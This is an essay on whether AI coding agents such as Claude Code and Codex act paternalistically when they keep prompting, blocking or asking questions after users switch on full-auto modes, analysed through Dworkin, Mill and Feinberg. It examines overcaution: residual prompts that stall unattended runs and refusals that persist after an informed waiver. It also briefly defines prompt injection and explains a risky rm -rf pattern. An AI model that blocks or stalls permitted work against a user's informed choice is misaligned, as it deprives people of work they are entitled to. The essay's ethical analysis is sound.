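# Paternalism and user autonomy when AI agents override a full-auto setting

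## Full-auto settings, overrides and the meaning of paternalism

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks on a computer, by editing files, running commands, sending messages and sometimes spending money. Many agents ask the user before taking riskier actions, and many let the user turn these requests off. Some keep asking, refusing or checking even then. Whether they should is a new case of an old ethical problem, paternalism, which means interfering with a person's choice, without their consent, for their own good.

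Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to move an old codebase to a new version of a library, turns off all approval requests and goes home for the night. Forty minutes later, the agent reaches a command to delete a directory and stops to ask whether to go ahead. In the morning it is still waiting for an answer, with about a tenth of the job done. The directory held only leftover build files. The developer would have approved the deletion, and seemed to have done so already by turning off approval requests.

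### What the setting switches off

The model inside an agent produces text and relies on a surrounding program to act on a computer. Some of that text consists of tool calls, which are structured requests that name a tool (such as a shell, file editor or browser) and give the details to pass to it, such as a command to delete a particular directory. The program runs each call and returns the result to the model, which then writes the next call.

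The program around the model can pause between the model's request for an action and running it. One such pause is a confirmation, in which the program shows the user a proposed action and runs it only if the user approves. In the Manual mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, most file edits, shell commands and network connections require confirmation. This gets tiresome even during the day. The blog post *permission prompts* describes starting a long task, walking away, and coming back ten minutes later to find that Claude Code had stopped at the first unfamiliar command.

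A full-auto setting lets an agent act without waiting for the user's approval. In Claude Code it is a mode called bypassPermissions, which a user can start with the flag `--dangerously-skip-permissions`. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* distinguishes two controls in its coding agent, Codex. The sandbox limits what the agent's commands can technically reach, and the approval policy determines when Codex must stop and ask. A user can set approvals to "never" and keep the sandbox, so that the agent does what it can within the sandbox without asking. The user can also drop both with a flag whose short form is `--yolo`. Giving up confirmations is therefore a separate decision from giving up the sandbox's protection, even if people often make both decisions together.

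Product names don't reliably show which decision someone has made. Codex used to have a `--full-auto` flag, which was gone by August 2026, according to *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026). A sample configuration with that name in OpenAI's documentation kept the sandbox and had the agent ask before acting outside it.

Roughly 20 percent of new users' Claude Code sessions run with full auto-approval, and the share passes 40 percent as users gain experience, according to Anthropic usage figures reposted by CFA UK. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often than beginners do, so many of them seem to have switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in, which is hard to call careless. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give a less flattering account of users at OpenAI. They report that constant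 requests push people towards full access or sweeping exceptions, and that a sizable minority had allowed every command that began with "python". The decision to give up confirmations in advance, the waiver, can come from expertise or exhaustion, and the setting doesn't show which.

### Four kinds of override

An override is any pause, refusal or substituted review that happens even though the user has waived confirmations. Who imposed the override and what the user can do about it both depend on its kind.

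The developer in the story saw a residual prompt, a confirmation that still appears under a full-auto setting. The vendor may have built it in. Claude Code keeps a few, including one for deleting critical directories, and Codex always requires approval for a call to an outside tool whose own description labels it destructive. An employer can also require a prompt for services it connects to the agent. Users can add prompts themselves by writing "ask" rules in Claude Code, such as one requiring confirmation before any push to a shared code repository. These rules also apply in bypass mode.

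As of November 2026, Claude Code handles these two cases differently when the user doesn't answer. If a question about a critical deletion goes unanswered for two minutes, the program denies the command and the agent continues with the rest of the job. If the question comes from the user's own rule, Claude Code waits for an answer, even overnight, so a developer who finds a session stalled in the morning may well have written the rule that stalled it.

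A hard stop blocks an action without asking the user, who cannot lift the block from within the mode they are using. In every mode, including bypass, Claude Code refuses certain Windows commands for deleting system directories. Employers can also impose hard stops. Under OpenAI's *Managed configuration*, a company's administrators can set requirements that staff cannot override. An employee whose settings conflict with them gets a compatible lesser setting and a notice. OpenAI restricts its own staff in this way, and the configuration in its *running codex safely* permits only a read-only sandbox or one that allows writing in the workspace, which rules out full access. A user's own "deny" rule is also a hard stop, though the user can remove it in the settings.

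Under classifier review, a second model judges each proposed action in place of the user. Codex calls this Auto-review and Claude Code calls it auto mode. Trębacz and colleagues report a snapshot from inside OpenAI in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed within the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewing model approved 713 of the remaining 720 and refused 7, after which the agent found a safer route in 4 cases and stopped to ask a person in 3. Classifier review is an override when a vendor or an employer substitutes it for a waiver the user has made, but not when the user knowingly chose it.

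Current versions of Claude Code start interactive sessions in auto mode. In *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems*, Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues (2026) audited 30 AI products and argue that this default gives users less control than they should have. They want users to decide, for each type of action, what the agent may do alone, and they want the agent to ask when the user hasn't decided.

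In the remaining kind of override, the model chooses to stop and ask a question instead of making its next tool call, though no rule requires it to. Switching off confirmations does not prevent this. According to figures reposted by CFA UK, Claude Code stops for clarification on the most complex tasks more than twice as often as people interrupt it. This behavior comes partly from training, so the vendor influences it. Anthropic's *trustworthy agents* treats it as a matter of balance, since an agent that keeps pausing loses most of the autonomy that made it useful, while one that never pauses may misread what the user wanted. Many of these questions concern preferences that only the user can supply, and they protect nobody.

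### Dworkin's three conditions

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* entry, suggests an analysis that fits the story fairly well. One party acts paternalistically towards another by doing something, or by leaving it undone, when all of these hold:

1. The act or omission interferes with the other person's liberty or autonomy.
2. The other person has not consented to it.
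3. The only reason for it is a belief that it will improve that person's welfare, or in some way promote their interests, values or good.

The company whose engineers wrote a built-in prompt is the interfering party. When the model itself decides to ask a question, it is less clear whether anything holds a belief about the user's good, so a judgment about whether the question is paternalistic may have to rely on the reasons of the people who trained the model.

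Interference is harder to establish than the lost night suggests, because the prompt forbade nothing and one keystroke would have let the deletion through. Dworkin describes a similar puzzle. A father who doubts his child's sense with money leaves the child's share to a sibling, to spend in the child's interest. The child had no legal claim to the inheritance, so it is not obvious that the father has interfered with anything. A vendor could similarly argue that nobody has a claim to an agent that never asks, but that argument is much weaker once the vendor offers a mode whose whole point is not asking. Dworkin also counts imposing requirements or conditions among the clear cases of interference, and the prompt imposed a condition by requiring somebody to be present to approve the deletion. *Internal and External Paternalism* uses a slightly wider definition, under which interfering with a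 person's decision-making is enough. The developer had decided to be absent, and the prompt defeated that decision regardless of what happened to the directory.

Whether the developer consented depends on what they knew. Dworkin requires only that consent be absent, so a developer who had never heard of the exception meets his condition, as does anyone unaware of what is being done to them. A developer who had read that such deletions always bring up a prompt, and chose the mode anyway, has arguably consented to the prompt as part of the mode, though only in the weak sense that people consent to terms they cannot negotiate.

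If the prompt came from an "ask" rule that the developer wrote last spring, the agent was not being paternalistic, because it was following the developer's own instruction. Perhaps the later, general waiver should cancel the rule, but the rule is more specific, and the developer can delete it in a minute.

The reason for the override also matters, and here the word "only" is important. Anthropic gives the example of a user who tells an agent to cancel "my job" on a shared computing cluster. The agent looks through the running jobs, picks the one with the closest name and tries to delete it. The classifier blocks the deletion because the user may have meant a different job and this one may belong to somebody else. Protecting another person's job is not paternalism towards the user. Checking which job the user meant isn't really paternalism either, since it serves the user's instruction.

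Reasons will often be mixed like this. A vendor that prompts before a deletion may care about the user's files, about colleagues who share the disk, and about its own reputation. Dworkin leaves open whether "only" is too strong, and how to judge a legislature that passes a law for paternalistic reasons when sufficient other reasons were available. One workable test is whether the vendor would still insist on the prompt, for the sake of the user's files, if the agent ran in a disposable container that held nobody else's data. If so, the override is paternalistic. By that test the vendor's prompt in the story is a mild case of paternalism, provided that the build files mattered to no one else and the developer had not known the prompt was coming.

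### Soft and hard paternalism, nudges and consent

A paternalistic override may still be justified. Soft paternalism is the view that interference is justified only where a choice is not sufficiently informed or voluntary, or in order to find out whether it is. *Paternalism* (Arneson, 1998) limits such interference to actions that the person did not choose "in a substantially voluntary way". Hard paternalism is the view that one may sometimes override even an informed and voluntary choice for the chooser's good. A soft paternalist can defend asking about the directory if there is real doubt whether the developer foresaw deletions, but must stop interfering once the developer says yes. Only a hard paternalist can defend keeping the prompt for someone who has read everything and still wants it gone.

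A nudge is a change in how options are presented that steers choice while leaving every option open and easy to choose. The name `--dangerously-skip-permissions` works like one, since anyone can use the flag but must type the word "dangerously" to do so. Dworkin doubts that nudges count as paternalism on his analysis, because a warning label on a cigarette packet does not interfere with a smoker's liberty. A prompt that halts a night's work is more than a nudge, because the user loses working time if it goes unanswered.

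Competence is the ability to make a particular decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* entry, which is about patients, divides it into expressing a choice, understanding the facts, appreciating that they apply to oneself, and reasoning with them. A competent user of an agent can understand what the setting does, what may go wrong and what the alternatives are. Because competence depends on the decision, the same person may be competent to waive confirmations on a test project but not on a company's servers. Misjudging someone's competence harms them, either by taking away a competent person's power to direct their own life or by leaving an incompetent person unprotected.

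Informed consent, also a medical idea, is a competent person's voluntary permission, given with an understanding of what they are permitting. Beauchamp and Faden (1995), in *Informed Consent*, list its parts, and five of them carry over to software:

- Disclosure means that somebody has told the person the material facts, the ones a reasonable person would need in order to choose.
- Understanding means that the person has taken those facts in. A signature or a silence after the explanation does not establish it.
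- Voluntariness means that nobody else controls the choice, by threats or by engineering the outcome.
- Competence is the ability to understand and decide, and it comes before the rest. Without it, disclosure has nobody to reach.
- Authorization means that the person gives permission and knows that it is permission. Merely going along with a proposal falls short.

People in charge of consent easily overlook that last element. In a 1982 survey that Beauchamp and Faden cite, only 26 percent of American physicians said that informed consent had anything to do with a patient's giving permission or agreeing to treatment. For this reason, Beauchamp and Faden distinguish informed consent as an autonomous authorization from informed consent as whatever approval an institution's rules treat as valid. A person can give either without the other.

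Software produces a lot of institutional consent. When someone first starts an interactive session with bypass mode enabled, Claude Code shows a warning and asks them to accept responsibility for actions taken without permission checks. Accepting adds a line to a settings file, and later sessions skip the warning. An organization can set the same line for its staff, including people who have never seen the warning. Disclosure is also patchy. Kochar and colleagues found that only 40 percent of the settings and actions in their audit had documentation of their default state. How much this matters depends on the stakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* entry argues that, in medicine, the need for robust consent grows with the risk and impact of what is to be done. Similarly, a quick click may be enough for a scratch project but far too little for a production database.

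Some overrides are therefore easy to defend, because the user never understood the setting or never really authorized it. It is harder to say when an override wrongs a competent user who knew what the setting did, chose it freely and meant it, and when it serves that user or protects someone else.

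## Claude Code's bypass mode: the prompts that survived the user's waiver

Users can knowingly waive confirmations only if they know which ones the setting removes. Anthropic changed which prompts remained in Claude Code's bypass mode several times during 2026, adding some in March, removing them in May and adding different ones in November. A prompt before catastrophic deletions remained after the May change, and Anthropic offered no general switch to turn it off until the autumn.

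### The warning and the advice

People use this mode because answering permission prompts is slow. TrueFoundry, which sells a managed runtime for the agent, says in *claude code dangerously skip permissions* that a ten-file refactor requires more than 30 prompts. But Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that skipping permissions can have destructive results and that nobody should do it outside an isolated environment.

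An isolated environment here means a container (a walled-off set of processes with its own files) or a virtual machine (a whole simulated computer), either of which can be deleted after the job. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends ones without internet access, where the agent cannot damage the host machine. This is mostly advice, since a user can start bypass mode from an ordinary account on an ordinary laptop. But on Linux and macOS, Claude Code will not start in this mode with administrator (root) privileges unless it detects that it is running in a sandbox.

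Claude Code exits if a user declines the warning that asks them to accept responsibility. If they accept, it records the answer under the key `skipDangerousModePermissionPrompt` and does not show the warning again unless somebody removes the key or changes it to "false". A non-interactive run, in which a script gives Claude Code one instruction and collects the result, shows no warning, so a person who uses bypass mode only through scripts may never see it. Claude Code will not start a background session in bypass mode, however, until it finds a recorded acceptance.

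A project cannot waive the permission prompts on the user's behalf. Since September 1, Claude Code has ignored bypass settings in a project's own files, according to the table of changes in Morph's *claude --dangerously-skip-permissions (2026)* (2026). Without this rule, opening a stranger's repository could turn off the prompts.

Claude Code stores the acceptance as a plain "true" and doesn't record which version the user was running or which prompts that version skipped. When Anthropic made the mode skip more prompts in May, an acceptance from April still applied, so whatever consent the user had given was to a shorter list.

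### Protected folders, March to May 2026

On March 17, 2026, Anthropic released version 2.1.78 of Claude Code, which required the agent to ask before writing to `.git`, `.claude` and other protected directories in bypass mode. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) lists the change as a fix for a bug that had left these directories "writable without a prompt".

There is a decent case for these prompts. The `.git` folder holds a project's version history, which developers normally use to recover from an agent's mistakes. The `.claude` folder holds the agent's configuration for the project, which can include the user's "ask" and "deny" rules, so a prompt before a write there may keep the agent from carelessly overwriting one of the user's instructions while carrying out another. Anthropic says it protects these paths to prevent accidental corruption of repository state and Claude's configuration.

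Users saw the fix as a bug. The website Robo Rhythms reports GitHub issue 36168, titled "bypass permissions now broken in all interfaces", and complains that the flag "no longer does what it says". SynapseAI's *Bypass permission mode still prompts for permissions* summarizes issue 37653, in which a user selected bypass at the start of a session, still got prompts, and felt that this defeated the purpose of the option.

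A few complaints don't show how many users minded, but the complaint is a good one. Whether something is a bug depends on what users were told the product would do, and they were told that a flag called `--dangerously-skip-permissions` would skip permissions. Anthropic could reply that a name is not a specification, and that no developer who asks for a refactor wants their version history damaged. That reply justifies prompting before a harmful write, but it is much weaker for ordinary edits, since the same prompt appeared for writes that would corrupt the configuration and writes the user had just requested.

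Version 2.1.126, released on May 1, removed these prompts after 45 days. According to the release notes, *anthropics/claude-code v2.1.126*, the flag now skips prompts for writes to `.claude/`, `.git/`, `.vscode/`, shell configuration files and other previously protected paths. The notes add that "catastrophic removal commands still prompt as a safety net". Anthropic repeated this exception in its summary of that week's changes but gave no reason for the reversal in either place, so it is unclear whether the complaints influenced it.

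### When a variable is empty

The exception covers `rm` and `rmdir`, the standard commands for deleting files and folders, when they target what Anthropic calls a critical path. Critical paths include the root of the file system, the folders directly under it (such as `/usr`), the user's home directory, and the directory the agent is working in together with its parents. Claude Code asks about such a deletion even if the user has set an "allow" rule or attached a script that approves tool calls in advance. Anthropic says that this "circuit breaker guards against model error." The prompt is meant to stop a command that the agent has probably got wrong, even if the user has given general permission.

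One of the commands it catches looks harmless. Suppose the agent wants to empty a build folder and has stored the folder's location in a variable called DIR. It writes:

`rm -rf "$DIR"/*`

The `-r` tells `rm` to delete folders along with everything inside them, and the `-f` tells it not to ask or complain. What happens next depends on the variable:

1. Before running the command, the shell replaces `$DIR` with the variable's value. If that value is `/home/ana/app/build`, the command becomes `rm -rf /home/ana/app/build/*`.
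2. The shell then replaces the asterisk with the names of the files and folders at that location. `rm` deletes them, and the build folder is empty, as the agent intended.
3. Suppose instead that the agent misspelled the variable's name when setting it, or that the step which should have set it failed. By default the shell treats a missing variable as empty text and reports no error. The command becomes `rm -rf /*`.
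4. The asterisk now stands for the top-level folders of the machine, such as `/etc`, `/home` and `/usr`, and `rm` starts working through them.

The quotation marks protect against spaces in a folder's name but don't help here. On an ordinary account, `rm` will fail on most system files because it lacks permission, but it can still delete the user's documents and projects. With root privileges it could delete the system files too, which helps explain the refusal to start as root.

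The command's text is the same whether DIR holds a path or is empty. Claude Code checks it before the shell fills in the variable, so it treats every command of this form as a critical deletion, including some that would have been harmless. If the command is written as `rm -rf "${DIR:?}"/*`, the shell stops with an error when DIR is missing or empty, and Anthropic lets that version run in bypass mode without a prompt. The agent may therefore still empty the build folder, and the prompt mainly guards against an empty variable changing what the command deletes.

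A user can't turn off the remaining prompts by writing "delete whatever you need to" in the task. Anthropic explains that Claude Code, not the model, enforces the permission rules, so instructions to the model change what it attempts but not what Claude Code allows.

The check offers only partial protection. Anthropic warns that it can miss some commands, that programs other than `rm` and `rmdir` can delete critical paths, and that it does not replace a sandbox. Morph lists three releases, on September 15, October 2 and November 12, that fixed cases in which a dangerous deletion had run in bypass mode without the prompt.

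### Stalled runs, and a way to turn the prompt off

The most serious complaint about the deletion prompt is that nobody may be there to answer it. Anthropic itself suggests the flag for running "fully unattended inside a container", among other uses. An unanswered prompt stops the work and is arguably worse than a refusal, which at least lets the agent try something else. In non-interactive runs, Claude Code already denied the few calls that would otherwise have prompted the user, so the developer who lost a night of running time was the one who started an ordinary terminal session and went to bed.

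Anthropic dealt with this in stages, according to Morph's timeline. From September 18, the prompt named the offending command and suggested the guarded version, so that an agent could recover by rewriting it. On September 23, version 2.1.281 added the two-minute limit on unanswered prompts. A user who is present can press any key to stop the countdown. After three unanswered prompts in one session, Claude Code stops showing them and immediately denies further critical deletions until the user sends a new message. From October 22, the desktop app and the VS Code extension denied the command without waiting and gave the same hint about rewriting it.

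This answers most of the complaint. A false alarm used to waste the rest of the night, and now it wastes about two minutes and requires rewriting a line. But an agent that gives up on clearing an old build folder may go on to test the wrong files, and the user will only find out later. Users who would rather have the agent wait can turn off the time limit. On November 6, Anthropic (2026) added a setting for users who don't want it to wait at all, `permissions.denyInsteadOfPrompting`, which denies any call that would otherwise wait on a prompt.

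Since version 2.1.311, released between October 22 and November 6, users have also been able to remove the deletion prompt from bypass mode by setting a variable called `CLAUDE_CODE_EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY_SKIP_PERMISSIONS`. Claude Code reads this variable only from the environment in which the user starts the program and ignores it in settings files. At startup, it prints the variable's status. Anthropic advises setting the variable only in an isolated environment "whose contents you can afford to lose".

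The option has no effect in the desktop app or the VS Code chat panel, or when a "deny" or "ask" rule covers shell commands, edits or reads. A user who wrote a single "ask" rule about pushing code therefore also keeps Anthropic's deletion prompt, whether or not they want it.

Bypass mode then began to require more confirmations again. On November 12, Claude Code started to request confirmation before finishing a sign-in to an outside tool server, even in bypass mode. According to the notes for version 2.1.326, released four days later and reprinted in Releasebot's *Claude Code Updates & Release Notes* (2026), "some tool calls in bypass permissions mode" now need approval, or are denied if no one can be asked. The release also made Claude Code request approval for more commands in PowerShell, the Windows shell, and refuse some of them.

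The notes don't list the calls. Vendors sometimes keep security changes vague to avoid helping attackers, and that may be the reason here, though Anthropic doesn't say so. This is worse for the user than the March change in one respect. The March prompts concerned named folders, so a developer could read the changelog and plan around them. A developer who runs an agent overnight on version 2.1.326 won't know which calls "some" covers until one fails.

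### Who decided on each prompt

In September, Anthropic listed six kinds of action that no mode approves automatically. The table sorts them by whose decision each prompt enforces and adds the changes from November.

| Whose decision | What still needs approval or an answer in bypass mode |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | `rm` or `rmdir` on a critical path, unless the user has set the new variable |
| Anthropic | Questions that the model puts to the user through a built-in question tool |
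| Anthropic | Messages arriving from another of the user's sessions, unless that session also bypasses prompts or the user has set a rule for incoming messages |
| Anthropic | Sign-ins to outside tool servers, and the unlisted calls added in version 2.1.326 |
| The developer of an outside tool | Calls to a tool that its developer has marked as requiring user interaction |
| The organization | Calls to connected services that the organization has set to "ask" |
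| The user | Anything that matches the user's own "ask" rule |
| Whoever turned the setting on | File reads outside the working directories, and messages to the user's sessions on other machines, where a setting restricts them |

Only Anthropic's rows clearly raise the question of paternalism, and not all of them do. When the model asks which of two designs the user prefers, it is seeking information it lacks. The message check covers instructions from a session that may be running under tighter rules than the one receiving them. The organization's prompts protect the organization's services, and an employee's waiver can't remove that protection.

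Anthropic's changes in November both extended and narrowed the reach of the user's own "ask" rules. On November 6 it extended an "ask" rule on all shell commands to a monitoring tool that bypass mode had previously let through. On November 9 it exempted tool calls made by mods, which are add-on code that runs inside Claude Code. These calls now raise no prompt "even under your own ask rules", in Anthropic's words, although "deny" rules and organization policy still apply. This exemption is strange, because the prompts that a user has personally asked for have the best claim of any in the table to survive a general waiver.

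### What the user gave up

Suppose the developer with the build folder has turned on bypass mode and the agent produces the command with the empty variable. Whether the prompt goes against the developer's wishes depends on what the waiver covered.

On a narrow reading, the developer waived only the prompts for actions they intended. They were tired of approving test runs and file edits that they would have approved every time. Deleting the home directory was never part of the job, so a prompt about it doesn't reopen a decision they had made. The philosopher John Stuart Mill makes a similar point with his example of a man about to cross a bridge that he doesn't know is unsafe. Anthropic's phrase about guarding against model error fits this reading, because it implies that the deletion is the agent's mistake rather than the user's choice.

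On a broad reading of the waiver, the developer also accepted the risk that the agent would make mistakes, and there are good reasons to read it this way. A flag that skipped prompts only for actions the user intended would not be dangerous, and it would be odd to ask people to accept responsibility for nothing worse than what they had requested. Anthropic states in its documentation that the mode offers "no protection against prompt injection or unintended actions". Prompt injection is hostile text that the agent reads and then obeys. Confirmations are also useful because they catch actions the user did not intend. A program that could reliably identify those actions in advance would not need to ask about the rest, so people who give up confirmations mostly give up that protection, even if they don't think of it that way.

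The broad reading of the waiver seems closer to what the documentation tells users, but that doesn't mean the deletion prompt wrongs them. People who accept a risk usually don't mind if somebody reduces it with little inconvenience to them. Someone who leaves a bicycle unlocked has accepted that it may be stolen, but would still be glad if a neighbor shouted at the thief. They would be less glad if the neighbor locked the bicycle and took the key away. On this view, the inconvenience of the prompt matters more than the exact scope of the waiver. The deletion prompt appears for a narrow class of commands, concerns a loss that could be total, and since September has delayed an absent user by about two minutes, so most people who accepted the risk of mistakes would probably keep the prompt.

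The March prompts are hard to justify under either reading of the waiver. They interrupted many writes that users had intended, and even the narrow reading waives prompts for those writes. The prompts also had no time limit.

Some users would not keep the deletion prompt. A developer who rebuilds a disposable container after every run can easily recover from mistakes, so the prompt protects nothing there. Claude Code drops its objection to root in some sandboxes it recognizes, but the documentation describes no such exception for the deletion prompt. Anthropic fairly points out that even a sandboxed command can delete the working directory, which answers part of these users' complaint. People often give a container access to their real project folder so that the agent can work on it, and the container then protects the laptop but not the project.

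That answer fails where the developer has a copy of everything and knows it. Before version 2.1.311, no general setting let such a person make the broad waiver cover these prompts. They could approve one deletion, but no "allow" rule could extend that approval to the next. Anthropic did let users give a standing answer, but only by attaching a script that replied to the prompt each time it appeared. Soft paternalism justifies intervening only until it is clear that a choice is informed, so it gives little support to asking the same informed person again and again, or to making them automate the reply. Protecting other people might still justify the prompt on a shared machine, where `/data` may hold a colleague's work, but not in the developer's own container.

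The variable made this much simpler in terminal sessions, at least for users with no conflicting rules. The ordinary flag now works roughly as a narrow waiver, and a user who wants a broad one can also set the variable. But the variable covers only what the deletion check flags, so it does not apply to the calls that version 2.1.326 added. Because Anthropic hasn't listed those calls, a user cannot judge whether they are mistakes worth catching or part of the work the agent was supposed to do without asking.

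## Mill's unsafe bridge: stopping people from what they did not choose

Stopping a command that the user never wanted might not go against the user. The classic statement of this idea is Mill's bridge example in the last chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), where he asks how far anyone may go to protect people from accidents. A public officer, or anyone else, sees a person about to cross a bridge that has been found unsafe, and there is no time to warn them. Mill says the officer may seize the person and turn them back "without any real infringement of his liberty".

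Mill reasons that liberty "consists in doing what one desires", and the traveler does not desire to fall into the river. They want to reach the other side, and the bridge won't get them there. If Mill is right, the officer has hardly interfered with the traveler's liberty, which is a bolder claim than saying that the officer had a good reason to interfere. On Dworkin's analysis, the case would then barely count as paternalism.

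Mill gives a different answer where there is "only a danger of mischief". Only the traveler can judge whether their motive justifies the risk. Someone fetching a doctor, for example, might sensibly cross a bridge that gives way one time in twenty. The officer should therefore warn the traveler but let them cross, unless the traveler is a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to think properly. Certainty matters because almost nobody wants to fall, so the officer can infer that a person walking towards a certain fall has probably made a mistake. The officer can't infer this when a fall is only possible, because many people accept some risk to get what they want.

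An unsafe bridge usually poses only a danger of harm, not a certainty, so a strict reading of Mill would almost never let the officer seize anyone. The philosopher C. L. Ten, in the Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism*, instead emphasizes the traveler's ignorance. That seems the more sensible reading, because the traveler hasn't weighed the risk at all.

Mill reasons similarly about the sale of poisons. The law may insist on a warning label, because the buyer "cannot wish not to know" that the drug is poisonous. Requiring a doctor's certificate for every sale would go too far, because it would make the drug expensive, and sometimes impossible, to get for legitimate uses. Claude Code's warning before bypass mode is like the label, while a confirmation prompt that nobody is around to answer is more like the certificate.

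### Feinberg's test of voluntariness

Joel Feinberg, a philosopher of law, turned Mill's bridge example into a general test of voluntariness in his 1971 essay "Legal Paternalism". He treats voluntariness as a matter of degree. A person takes a risk fully voluntarily if they know all the relevant facts and nobody is coercing them. Misinformation, compulsion, excitement, drink and immaturity each make the choice less voluntary. Someone who sprinkles arsenic on their scrambled eggs, thinking it is salt, is near the bottom of the scale. Feinberg says such a person's choices are "just as alien to him as the choices of someone else", so protecting a person from them is much like protecting that person from a stranger.

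An onlooker often can't tell how voluntary a choice is. If a policeman sees a man about to chop off his own hand, Feinberg lets him use force, because hardly anyone would freely choose to do that. But the policeman can only presume that the choice isn't voluntary, and the man must have a chance to rebut that presumption before a tribunal. The stronger the presumption, the stricter the evidence the tribunal should demand. It should determine "whether the choice really is his", not whether the choice is wise. Feinberg therefore allows interference when a harmful choice is substantially nonvoluntary, or when a temporary stop is necessary to find out whether it is.

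He tests this on a patient, Richard Roe, who asks a doctor for a harmful drug. If Roe believes the drug is harmless, the doctor may refuse because he is wrong about a medical fact. If Roe says he wants to be harmed, the doctor may suspect that something is wrong with him, though Roe could in principle convince a panel otherwise. The hardest case is when Roe knows the drug will very likely harm him and thinks the pleasure is worth it. If the drug gives an hour of mild euphoria and then a painful death, the bargain is so bad that it casts doubt on whether he really chose it. If the drug is more like tobacco, the state may keep reminding him of the dangers, and perhaps tax the drug, but may not ban it.

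Feinberg judges how bad a bargain is by how likely and how serious the harm is, how likely the person is to get what they want, how much it is worth to them, and whether they could get it more safely. Outsiders can assess most of these factors, but they are badly placed to judge how much the goal is worth to someone else.

Feinberg "entirely recast" the essay for *Harm to Self* (1986), the third volume of his work on the limits of the criminal law. Richard Arneson explains in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* that the later theory protects a choice once it is "voluntary enough", a threshold that depends on how large and irreversible the harm is that the person will suffer or risks. Someone half asleep can choose lunch, for example, but would need to be wide awake to choose an amputation.

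Above that threshold, Feinberg's protection is absolute. Malm (2005) quotes him as calling sovereignty "an all or nothing concept", so the protection holds even when a small amount of coercion would prevent a large harm.

### An agent about to delete a home directory

Suppose an agent under a full-auto setting produces a command that would delete the user's home directory, and the program around the model holds the command before running it. Feinberg's test raises several questions about this case.

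Feinberg compares the arsenic eater's choice to a stranger's. In full-auto mode, the choice of a command nearly is someone else's, because the model wrote the command and the user may never have seen it. The user did authorize the agent to make choices, and that counts for something, but it doesn't mean the user chose each command, just as a person who lets an assistant do the shopping hasn't chosen every item in the basket.

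If the command names the home directory outright, the loss is close to certain. If the loss depends on whether a variable is empty, as with the build folder, the program has detected only a danger, and Mill's rule for dangers seems to allow nothing more than a warning. Feinberg also asks whether the user could reach the same goal by safer means. Here, the guarded version of the command clears the same folder without the risk, so the user gains nothing by running the risky one except the moment it would take to rewrite it.

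Mill's officer grabs the traveler because there is no time to warn him. A program can hold a command indefinitely, so a confirmation prompt both warns the user and holds him back. A user at the keyboard is held back for only a few seconds, so there seems little to complain about.

Very few people want to lose their home directory, but somebody clearing a laptop before selling it might. The program can presume that the user doesn't want the deletion, but it must go ahead if they say they do. Since so much is at stake, it could fairly ask them to type the directory's name instead of pressing a key, which is a small version of the stricter evidence Feinberg asks for. A soft paternalist could not defend a block with no override against a user who has made their wishes clear, because the block would no longer be a way of finding out what the user wants.

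The case for stopping the command also depends on the harm it would do. Ten points out that soft paternalism, which he calls weak paternalism, requires both a defect in the decision and a bad consequence. Feinberg would let a drunk walk home along a safe road, however little thought he had given it. Mill's bridge example does not justify a prompt that catches harmless slips, even though the user did not intend them.

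### The risk the user accepted

A user who knowingly accepted the risk of the agent's mistakes has a good objection to all this. They are like the Roe who knows the odds and thinks the bargain is worth it. Mill says to warn such people and then let them proceed, and Anthropic has already warned them.

The usual reply is that accepting a general risk differs from choosing a particular accident. A hiker knows that some of the old footbridges along the way are rotten, and goes anyway because nobody can inspect them all. The hiker has not chosen to step on a particular rotten bridge, so a farmer who knows about it can grab the hiker's arm without disputing the decision to go hiking.

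As it stands, though, this reply would justify too much intervention. Nobody who takes a risk chooses the occasion on which it goes wrong. A gambler doesn't want to lose this particular bet, but that gives the casino no reason to cancel it. If an agent could step in whenever the user hadn't chosen the particular instance, no waiver would bind anybody, and the agent could bring back every confirmation the user had turned off.

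The farmer has a better case than a nervous relative who begs the hiker to avoid all bridges, because the farmer knows something about this bridge that the hiker didn't know when setting out. The relative is only questioning a decision the hiker has already made. The reply therefore supports an override only to the extent that the check can distinguish disasters from ordinary commands that resemble them.

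Some rough arithmetic shows how accurate the check has to be. Let *p* be the share of flagged commands that really would be disastrous, *L* the loss from a disaster, and *c* the cost of each pause. If the pause reliably prevents the disaster, a user who cares only about time gains from it when

*p* × *L* > *c*.

If rebuilding a home directory would take 200 hours, a two-minute pause is worthwhile as long as at least one flagged command in 6,000 is a real disaster. If the pause wastes an eight-hour night, the figure rises to one in 25. These numbers are invented, and an hour of a computer's time is rarely worth an hour of a person's. Still, a check that is easily accurate enough for someone at the keyboard may raise far too many false alarms for someone who has gone to bed.

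### When nobody is there to answer

Feinberg's temporary stop ends when the person who was stopped answers. The traveler can say "I know, let go of me", but a developer who is away can't reply. If the agent asks a question and waits all night for an answer, it in effect bans the action until morning, even though the developer left because the agent wasn't supposed to ask.

Holding back the one command is still safer, because the user can run a wrongly stopped deletion in the morning but can't recover a wrongly deleted directory without a backup. This supports denying the command and letting the rest of the job continue, as Claude Code now does after two minutes without an answer. But some runs are worthless if they don't finish by a certain hour, and sometimes the rest of the job depends on the deletion. A user who knows this can reasonably say in advance that they would rather take the risk.

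On Feinberg's theory, as Arneson explains it, the present self may commit the future self, and later regret does not make the earlier choice less voluntary. A developer is therefore entitled to make a decision at night that they will be furious about the next morning.

The one limit Mill sets on giving up one's own future choices is that people may not sell themselves into slavery, because the principle of freedom cannot require that anyone "should be free not to be free". Slavery is a poor comparison for a user who gives up every chance to approve an agent's actions. Ten notes that people give up part of their freedom whenever they sign a contract, and that slavery is different because it takes all of it permanently, whereas a user can leave bypass mode as soon as they are back at the keyboard.

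Ten imagines a traveler who objects to having been held back. The objection doesn't show that the officer was wrong to step in, because the officer couldn't have known about it beforehand, but it does make any further interference wrong. With an agent, how much one answer settles depends largely on what the user agreed to. Approving the deletion of one build folder shows that the user wanted that folder gone, not that they would want the home directory deleted an hour later. A user who says "Stop asking me about deletions" is making a decision about the risk itself, and if they have already seen a few prompts, they know fairly well what they are giving up.

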